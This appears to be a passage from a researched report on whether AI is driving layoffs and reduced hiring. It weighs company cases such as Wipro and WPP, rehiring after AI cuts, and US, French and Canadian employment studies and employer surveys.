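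Layoff trackers don't count this loss, other attrition or cuts to recruitment plans. Wipro had expected to hire 10,000 to 12,000 graduates in the year to March 2026 but lowered that to between 7,500 and 8,000, according to Outlook Business' *Wipro Cuts FY26 Fresher Intake Target to 7,500–8,000, Ramps Up AI-Focused Hiring*. This removed between 2,000 and 4,500 planned jobs without any layoffs. NITES, a group that represents Indian IT employees, said in August that more than 200 engineers with Wipro offers from July 2025 still had no joining date, according to Business Standard's *Wipro delaying onboarding of over 200 engineers selected in 2025* (2026).

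The fall may not last, however. Wipro hired only about 1,000 graduates between April and September, but it plans to bring the total to at least 7,500, the number it hired last year, by March 2027. To do so, it would have to hire about 6,500 more in six months, nearly as many people as it lost in the September quarter. Even after the fall, Wipro had about 3,000 more employees than in March 2025.

### How Wipro compares with other Indian IT companies

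Headcount at the other four of India's five largest IT companies grew in the quarter when Wipro's fell. HCLTech added 6,450 people, Infosys 4,480, TCS 4,258 and Tech Mahindra 1,928. Their combined increase of 17,116 is about a tenth of the 176,000 job cuts in the September reports.

Weak sales explain Wipro's fall in headcount better than AI does. If AI were the main reason, its competitors should have shrunk too, because they do similar work and are investing in AI on a comparable scale. Wipro's IT services revenue was only 0.3% higher in dollars than a year earlier. Infosys's grew 1.5% after adjusting for exchange rates, according to EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026). The gap is small, but Wipro's revenue also slipped slightly from the previous quarter while Infosys's rose 1.2%. As in the earlier example of the software company with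 100 programmers, higher output per person leads to fewer jobs when customers don't want more work.

Figures for a single quarter can also be misleading. HCLTech's headcount fell by 3,292 between April and June, before its autumn recruitment, and a journalist writing in July could have made the company look like Wipro. Over the year to September, HCLTech's headcount grew by about 3,700 and Infosys's by only 551.

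Gaurav Vasu, founder of the research firm UnearthInsight, expected the five companies to add fewer than 30,000 to 40,000 people over the financial year, the lowest in a decade, and did not regard the hiring as a revival. But he thought their headcount was still growing roughly in line with revenue. If so, AI had not yet let these companies as a group take on much more work without adding staff.

Headcount leaves out some of the people who do the work. TCS's chief financial officer, Samir Seksaria, told analysts in October that the company had hired more subcontractors to meet short-term skill needs. A company can therefore lay off employees and pay subcontractors to do new work, and neither its layoff count nor its headcount will include the subcontractors.

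### WPP's 600 role types

WPP, the British advertising group, had about 55,000 job titles for roughly 100,000 employees. When its board asked for higher productivity, the company used AI to help map what staff did each day and grouped the titles into 600 role types. Josh Bersin, who runs a human resources advisory firm, gave these figures in an interview with Grainger (2026) for *AI is rewriting the rules of job titles*. The Josh Bersin Company's *How WPP, The World’s Leading Ad Agency, Is Transforming Itself With AI* gives slightly different figures, with 60,000 titles reduced to fewer than 600.

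Reducing the number of titles does not in itself reduce the number of jobs. The 600 role types cover 85% of the workforce and average about 140 people each, which leaves around 15,000 employees outside them. Two people with different titles in different agencies may have been doing the same work. Once they share a role type, managers can see that one could take over the other's projects, or identify which of their tasks AI could do.

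The same information makes it easier to move people or to cut them, and WPP has been cutting jobs. Its workforce fell from 108,000 to 99,000 during 2025, according to AdNews' *‘Hundreds’ more jobs to go at WPP* (2026). By September 2026 it was reportedly planning up to 1,000 more cuts by the end of the year, according to dpa-AFX's *WPP Reportedly Plans Up To 1,000 More Job Cuts* (2026). These cuts are part of Elevate28, a restructuring plan that aims to save £500 million by 2028 and includes a push for employees to use AI, according to Fortune (2026).

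WPP had other reasons to shrink, since it was losing clients and revenue when Cindy Rose became chief executive in September 2025. AdNews reported that the savings would come partly from merging back-office departments and combining leadership teams, which companies did long before AI. WPP is a good example of a company changing its roles, but there is no count of new roles to compare with the 9,000 fewer employees, so it is weak evidence that companies replace the roles they cut with new ones.

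### Rehiring after AI layoffs

Some employers have reversed cuts they made because of AI. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia decided in 2025 that it no longer needed 45 customer service roles after it introduced a voice bot. It later withdrew the decision and said the roles "were not redundant", according to HRD's *When AI redundancies backfire*.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. Bordoloi (2026) reports in *The AI Boomerang* that customer satisfaction then fell, Klarna's chief executive admitted that the company "went too far", and it began hiring people for that work again. He also reports that Ford brought back veteran engineers after automated quality checks missed problems, and that IBM is rebuilding its entry-level recruitment after handing much of its human resources work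 to AI. He gives no numbers for these three companies, so it is hard to tell whether they reversed most of their cuts or only a small part.

Rehiring looks more common when measured by company than by worker. In a survey of employers by the staffing firm Robert Half, about 29% of companies that laid off workers after adopting AI had already rehired some of them, according to Rework (2026). A company that lays off 1,000 people and takes back ten counts toward that share. The analytics firm Visier tracked individuals and found that employers rehired 5.3% of the people they had laid off, as HRD reported. Visier's figure isn't limited to AI layoffs, so the two results are not directly comparable, but both could easily be correct.

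Gartner (2026), a research and consulting company, forecast in September that by 2029 employers would need to rehire 30% of the employees they had laid off and replaced with AI, often at a much higher cost. It reasons that a company loses knowledge and people it could later promote when it lays off workers. Gartner also expects strong competition when the company tries to replace those workers, because the world's labour force is growing slowly or shrinking.

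The argument is plausible, but Gartner published no survey or calculation to support the 30% figure. The forecast also says employers will "need" to rehire, which could include companies that need people but don't hire them. It is unclear whether the same people would return or others would fill similar jobs. Checking the forecast in 2029 would require a reliable count of people AI had replaced, which employers' stated reasons for job cuts don't provide.

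Gartner also has a commercial interest in forecasting that companies will regret their layoffs. It sells advice to technology executives, and the forecast supports the "talent remix" strategy Gartner recommends in the announcement, which is to use AI to reshape roles rather than to cut costs. This is a reason to give the forecast less weight than Gartner's survey data, though the forecast may still be right.

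Survey data suggest that AI had replaced fewer people than headlines implied, at least by late 2025. Gartner surveyed 321 managers of customer service departments in October 2025, and only 20% had reduced their staff because of AI. Most had kept staff numbers steady while serving more customers. The survey accompanied an earlier forecast by Gartner (2026) that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI would hire people for similar work under different job titles.

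Even if the September forecast came true, it would support the AI explanation more than the changing-roles explanation. If it held for the 142,393 AI-attributed cuts in Challenger's count, employers would need about 43,000 people again and could do without nearly 100,000. Gartner (2026) expects AI to create more jobs than it removes by 2028 or 2029, but those jobs could go to other people.

### Whether laid-off people get the new jobs

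If a company lays off 1,000 software testers and hires 1,000 AI engineers, its headcount stays the same but its roles change. "Redesign" is a fair description of the change to the company, but it understates the effect on the testers, who are left in much the same position as if AI had replaced them and the company had hired no one.

Employees who stay have the best chance of getting the new roles. Meta, for example, moved 7,000 employees into AI groups just before its May layoffs. Wipro has given more than 100,000 employees advanced AI training or certification, and says it has redeployed 20,000. If that is accurate, it is the strongest example of a company changing roles without replacing its workers, but Wipro has not said which jobs they moved to or how many later left.

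People who leave seem to have much poorer prospects of returning. Sharma said that those losing traditional IT jobs may lack the skills for the new ones, and that the gap between layoffs and replacement hiring was widening in some fields. Many of the new recruits at Infosys and HCLTech are graduates, while the people Sharma described as losing their jobs have 5 to 12 years of experience. Visier's figure of 5.3% also suggests that few people return to the employer that dismissed them.

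The research firm Forrester has warned that companies may refill posts abroad or at lower pay, and that the workers they laid off at home may not get them, according to Gadget Review's *The AI Boomerang*. These figures also don't count any former employees who find work elsewhere. The Week reported that job creation in India was moving towards manufacturing, logistics, health care and renewable energy, so a tester's next job may not be in IT.

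## What employment data and company surveys show about AI's effect

Employment among young Americans in the jobs AI could most easily do has weakened since late 2022, mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them. Employment records show much weaker signs that AI has caused layoffs. These records don't depend on the reasons employers give for job cuts, and they also cover hiring.

### How researchers look for AI's effect

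Nobody can observe how many people companies would employ if AI did not exist, so researchers compare occupations. They rate each occupation's AI exposure, the degree to which current AI could do its tasks. Then they track employment in the most and least exposed occupations, starting before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If employment in both groups would have changed at the same rate without AI, any gap that opens between them is an estimate of AI's effect. Several prominent studies use this design, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank.

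The comparison cancels out anything that affects all occupations equally, such as a general slowdown, but not what economists call confounders, which here are things that affect exposed occupations more than others. Exposed jobs are mostly office jobs, and office work went through several other changes at about the same time. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. Tech companies that had over-hired during the pandemic slowed their recruitment. Remote work spread, and jobs that people can do from home are easier to move abroad. Any of these could have opened a gap without AI.

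### The 19% gap among young Americans

*Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), is the best-known study of this kind. It uses payroll records from ADP, a company that processes pay for employers of more than 26 million Americans. The data cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of companies, from January 2021 to June 2026. The main exposure ratings come from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who had the AI model GPT-4 estimate how far language models could do the tasks in a US database of occupations. The economists sorted the occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed.

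Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the three least exposed groups grew by about 10%. Employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the least exposed jobs. A year earlier, this shortfall was 15%.

Older workers had no comparable gap. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew about 10%. Across all ages, employment rose 6% in the whole sample and 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the economists found no evidence of widespread job losses from AI.

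The gap among young workers barely affects the total because there are so few of them. Of every 1,000 people in the sample in November 2022, fewer than 100 were aged 22 to 25, and at most 57 of those were in the two most exposed groups. If that number had grown by 10%, it would have reached 63. Instead it fell to 51, a gap of about 12 jobs per 1,000.

Those jobs are missing mainly because companies hired fewer young people. The separation rate, the share of workers who leave an employer for any reason, fell after 2022 in jobs both more and less exposed to AI. Among young workers, it fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the others. One would expect the opposite if AI were pushing people out.

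The economists also used data from the AI company Anthropic on what people ask its model Claude to do. Anthropic separates requests for Claude to take over a task from requests for help with one. Employment of young people fell most in occupations where Claude mostly takes over. In occupations that scored one standard deviation higher for Claude taking over tasks, a typical difference between occupations, employment growth was about 10% lower among 22- to 25-year-olds but less than 1% lower among people over 40. Where people mostly used Claude for help, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers.

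This age pattern is some of the best evidence that AI affects hiring, because high interest rates or a shortage of cash would not obviously produce it. It also fits the view that companies are changing which roles they hire for. The economists suggest that AI is better at what people learn from textbooks than at what they learn on the job, which would make beginners easier to do without and experienced colleagues more productive.

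### Whether something else caused the gap

The gap gets much smaller when the economists adjust for education, but other adjustments change it little. The table compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. It uses companies with records back to 2018, so its first figure differs slightly from the 19% above.

| What the estimate adjusts for | Gap in percentage points |
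|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Whether people can do the job remotely | −17.3 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote job adverts and graduates together | −8.0 |

Adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect if AI is replacing the formal knowledge that colleges teach. But if young graduates are struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to the truth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. The lowest figure in the table is too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero.

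Over-hiring in tech can't explain the gap. The result hardly changed when the economists left out computer occupations, and it was only slightly smaller when they left out tech companies.

The table's evidence against interest rates as the cause is weaker than it looks. The most rate-sensitive occupations include construction, where AI can do little, so rates should have hurt jobs less exposed to AI more. But the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Still, the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall, which counts against rates as the main cause.

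The study has no direct measure of offshoring. The closest test uses jobs that people can't do remotely, such as bank teller, receptionist and file clerk, which would be hard to move abroad. Employment of young people also weakened in the jobs in this group that are more exposed to AI, so offshoring is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Researchers still disagree about how much remote work, rather than AI, has reduced the hiring of young people. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, reported on research concluding that working from home weakens employers' incentives to hire them. One such paper, by Lambert and Schindler (2026), found that the link between AI exposure and employment became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could with ADP's records and still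 found a link with AI. They think the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts instead. The two teams also defined junior employees differently, one by role and the other by age. Neither result settles the dispute, because the same jobs tend to be both remote and exposed to AI.

Frank and colleagues (2026) found that jobs exposed to AI had begun to deteriorate before ChatGPT existed. The ADP records show this as well. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, and by mid-2020 young workers in them had gained about 13 percentage points on their less exposed peers. They have since lost about 30 points. The first 13 returned them to their 2018 and 2019 level by November 2022. The other 17 came later, so a return to normal doesn't explain them. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers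 found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was available for only one month of that year, so something else probably started the decline, even if AI prolonged it.

A more serious limit is that the gap may be much smaller in the country as a whole. ADP's records overrepresent large companies and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large official survey, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21.3 and 23.1 points. They differ most in education, health care and public administration, where the official survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing better than their peers. Changes to the survey's weights in 2024 may explain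 part of the difference between the sources. The 19% figure therefore describes private office work more reliably than it describes the American economy.

The study provides less evidence on whether companies are cutting jobs to pay for AI investment. A company that needs cash for data centres may cut all kinds of jobs, including those with little exposure to AI. To allow for this, the economists compared more and less exposed jobs within the same company in the same month, which removes the effect of any financial pressure that affects the whole company equally. Young workers in exposed jobs still seemed to do worse, but these estimates varied in precision and were more sensitive than the main results to improvements in the data. AI spending could therefore still explain many layoffs at companies like Oracle and Meta, while something else reduces the hiring of beginners across many employers.

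### France's fall in permanent hires

French data also show a fall in hiring without a rise in departures. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the Banque de France in October 2026, compared permanent hires of young people across occupations. It found that these hires had fallen more since the end of 2022 in occupations whose tasks generative AI can most easily do or assist with. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

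Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the fall at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. That would be about 56,000 over nine months, or nearly a third of the 176,000 job cuts in the September reports, although that count was meant to cover the whole world. The number of jobs may have fallen by less than the number of hires, because contract terminations also declined, and an employer that loses fewer people can hire fewer and keep the same number of staff.

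Bergeaud and colleagues then compared companies and found that those reporting intensive use of AI did not differ significantly from others in total employment. This is a more direct test than comparing occupations, because it is based on whether companies use AI rather than whether they could. The result counts against the idea that AI has already led its heaviest users in France to shrink, though total employment can stay the same while the mix of staff changes.

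The comparison of occupations removes shocks that affected all French jobs equally, but it can't by itself separate AI's effect from that of other changes in office work. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28% fall in junior hires in office jobs and linked it to remote work, arguing that the more of a job people can do from home, the easier it is to automate. The American researchers disagree over the same overlap between remote work and automation.

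### Canada's fall in hiring across all jobs

Statistics Canada found a different pattern, with young people's hiring falling more in the jobs that AI affects least. It found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased separations since November 2022, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The agency used labour force surveys of people aged 15 to 64 from January 2006 to August 2026. It sorted jobs by exposure to AI and by complementarity, meaning whether AI is more likely to help workers or to take over their tasks.

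| Jobs | Hiring rate, six months before November 2022 | Hiring rate, six months before August 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 15–29, low AI exposure | 4.0% | 3.3% | −18% |
| Ages 15–29, vulnerable to replacement by AI | 3.2% | 3.0% | −6% |
| Coding-intensive, all ages | 2.5% | 1.9% | −24% |

If AI were the main reason young Canadians were struggling to find work, the second row should show the larger fall. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, pointed to US tariffs, changes in immigration and rapid population growth as other possible causes. CSLS, a Canadian economic research centre, said in its report *The Weakest Link* that a slowing economy is "clearly part of the explanation" for the poor youth job market.

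Coding is the one area where the Canadian figures resemble the American ones. Mehdi noted that the hiring rate for Canadian programmers had risen above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and that companies may have hired too many people. He thought observers often mistook the later adjustment for an effect of AI. This supports the over-hiring part of the cost-cutting explanation, at least in Canadian programming. But hiring had already halved to 2.5% before ChatGPT came out, and over-hiring explains further falls less well as the years pass.

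Statistics Canada's result doesn't rule out an effect on beginners. Its group of 15- to 29-year-olds includes many teenagers and students working in shops and restaurants, who aren't competing for the same jobs as recent graduates. Household surveys also include few people of a given age in a given occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found so much noise in the equivalent American survey that they used it only as a check. And if tariffs or immigration had a larger effect on jobs less exposed to AI, they could have hidden any effect of AI on the more exposed jobs.

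Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), an earlier study, found that employment had generally grown between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed the occupation was to AI. Together, the two studies suggest that a large effect on total employment in Canada is unlikely, though a small group of workers could still be worse off.

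### Whether companies that adopt AI cut more jobs

To test whether AI replaces workers, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared US states, using Anthropic's data on how much people in each state use Claude. They couldn't compare companies that adopt AI with similar companies that don't, because ADP had removed the companies' names. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19% in the states with the highest use, and fell least in the states with the lowest use. One would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, but states that use Claude heavily may also have more tech companies.

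Comparing companies is also difficult because they choose whether to adopt AI, and their reasons may themselves affect employment (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026). A growing company may have the money for both AI and new staff, which makes AI look good for employment. A struggling one may buy AI because it already plans to cut jobs, which makes AI look harmful. Companies may also stop hiring before they have adopted much AI because they expect it to improve.

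The Banque de France (2026) examined a survey of euro area companies and found that in manufacturing and services, companies that used AI more tended to expect more employment growth. It found no clear pattern in construction and trade. This doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because growing companies may be more likely to invest in AI. But the result doesn't fit well with the view that AI is the main cause of job cuts, since the companies that use it most should be among the first to need fewer people.

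*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), concluded that studies could not yet determine AI's total effect because too little time had passed and companies' adoption was still modest.

### What employers say AI has done to their workforce

In a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, two-thirds of respondents at organisations using AI said it had led to little or no change in the size of their workforce over the past year (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). Another 14% said AI had contributed to a smaller workforce, 8% reported a larger one and 13% didn't know. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June, and 1,521 of them worked at organisations that regularly used AI.

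Most of the 14% of organisations that reported reductions reported small ones. Of all organisations surveyed, 8% reported reductions of between 3% and 10%, 4% reported between 11% and 20%, and only 2% reported larger ones. If each change is taken as the midpoint of its range, and the largest changes as 25%, the reductions average about 1.6% across all organisations and the increases about 0.8%. By this rough estimate, AI had made the average organisation in the survey less than 1% smaller.

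Employers also predicted cuts more often than they made them. In 2025, 32% of respondents thought AI would shrink their workforce in the following year, more than twice the share that later reported it. The same was true of the 552 people who answered both surveys. In 2026, 39% expected a reduction. If the same proportion of those forecasts came true, about 17% would report one in 2027, but AI has improved so quickly that the proportion may change.

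One reason for the difference may be that time saved by individuals doesn't automatically save the company money. Eighty percent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. A company that can't find the savings in its accounts has less reason to think it can manage with fewer people.

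An official survey found even less change. Almost 90% of Canadian companies that had adopted AI told Statistics Canada that their employment had not changed, according to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*. The gap between that figure and McKinsey's two-thirds probably reflects who answered more than any difference between countries. More than a third of the McKinsey respondents who used AI worked for organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, while most companies in any country are small. Large companies have also gone further with AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task unaided. McKinsey's respondents held jobs at every level, so some were giving an impression of their employer rather than citing its records.

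Genre and Parpais (2026) report on a survey of about 7,000 French companies with at least 20 employees, carried out for France's central bank, the Banque de France, between February and April 2026. Two-thirds used generative AI, mainly in support functions, and 31% of the users had already seen productivity gains. They expected larger gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment. Purchasing managers in a worldwide S&P Global survey also expected, on balance, that AI investment would reduce employment slightly over the next 12 months. The share expecting a decrease was 2 percentage points higher than the share expecting an increase.

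These surveys are more consistent with a gradual reduction in jobs than with a sudden wave of layoffs. They date from the first half of 2026, so they don't cover any changes that followed the release of more capable models in the autumn. None included a question about whether companies were cutting jobs to pay for AI, and respondents asked about the effect of using AI might reasonably have left those cuts out.

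### Why hiring can fall without many layoffs

An employer that needs fewer junior employees can usually wait for some to leave instead of laying anyone off. Suppose a company has 100 junior employees and a quarter of them resign or are promoted each year, so it normally hires 25 replacements. If AI allows it to manage with 80, it needs to hire only 5 people in the first year and 20 a year after that. The number of junior jobs falls by 20%, but the number of openings falls by 80% in the first year, so people looking for their first job notice the change first.

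Waiting also saves the company severance pay, lets it keep people it has already trained and allows it to start hiring again if AI turns out to be less useful than it hoped.

The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment had risen since 2019 in occupations highly exposed to AI, mainly because unemployed people were finding jobs there more slowly. Rates of losing or leaving a job remained about the same in more and less exposed occupations. The comparison starts three years before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't be responsible for all of the increase. An Irish government report found that employers had adjusted to AI mainly through "changes in hiring and entry", according to Gizmodo.

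But a "low hire, low fire" job market can produce the same result without AI. Rodgers and Kassens (2026), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, think this explains much of young Americans' difficulty finding work. Slow hiring could affect occupations exposed to AI more because many require a degree, so people enter them later and more 22- to 25-year-olds are looking for a first job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds, though the younger group was small and its employment more volatile.

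National data can show few AI-caused layoffs even if AI has caused thousands at particular companies. Employers attributed 142,393 US job cuts to AI through November. Even if AI caused all of them and they had all already happened, they would make up only about 0.8% of the country's layoffs and discharges over those months, far too little for a study of separation rates to detect reliably.

Separation rates can also hide layoffs because they usually include resignations. If fewer people resign while more are laid off, the overall rate may not change. Claims for unemployment benefit are a better guide to layoffs, since people who resign generally don't qualify. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that Hyman and colleagues (2026), using claims in California, found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI.
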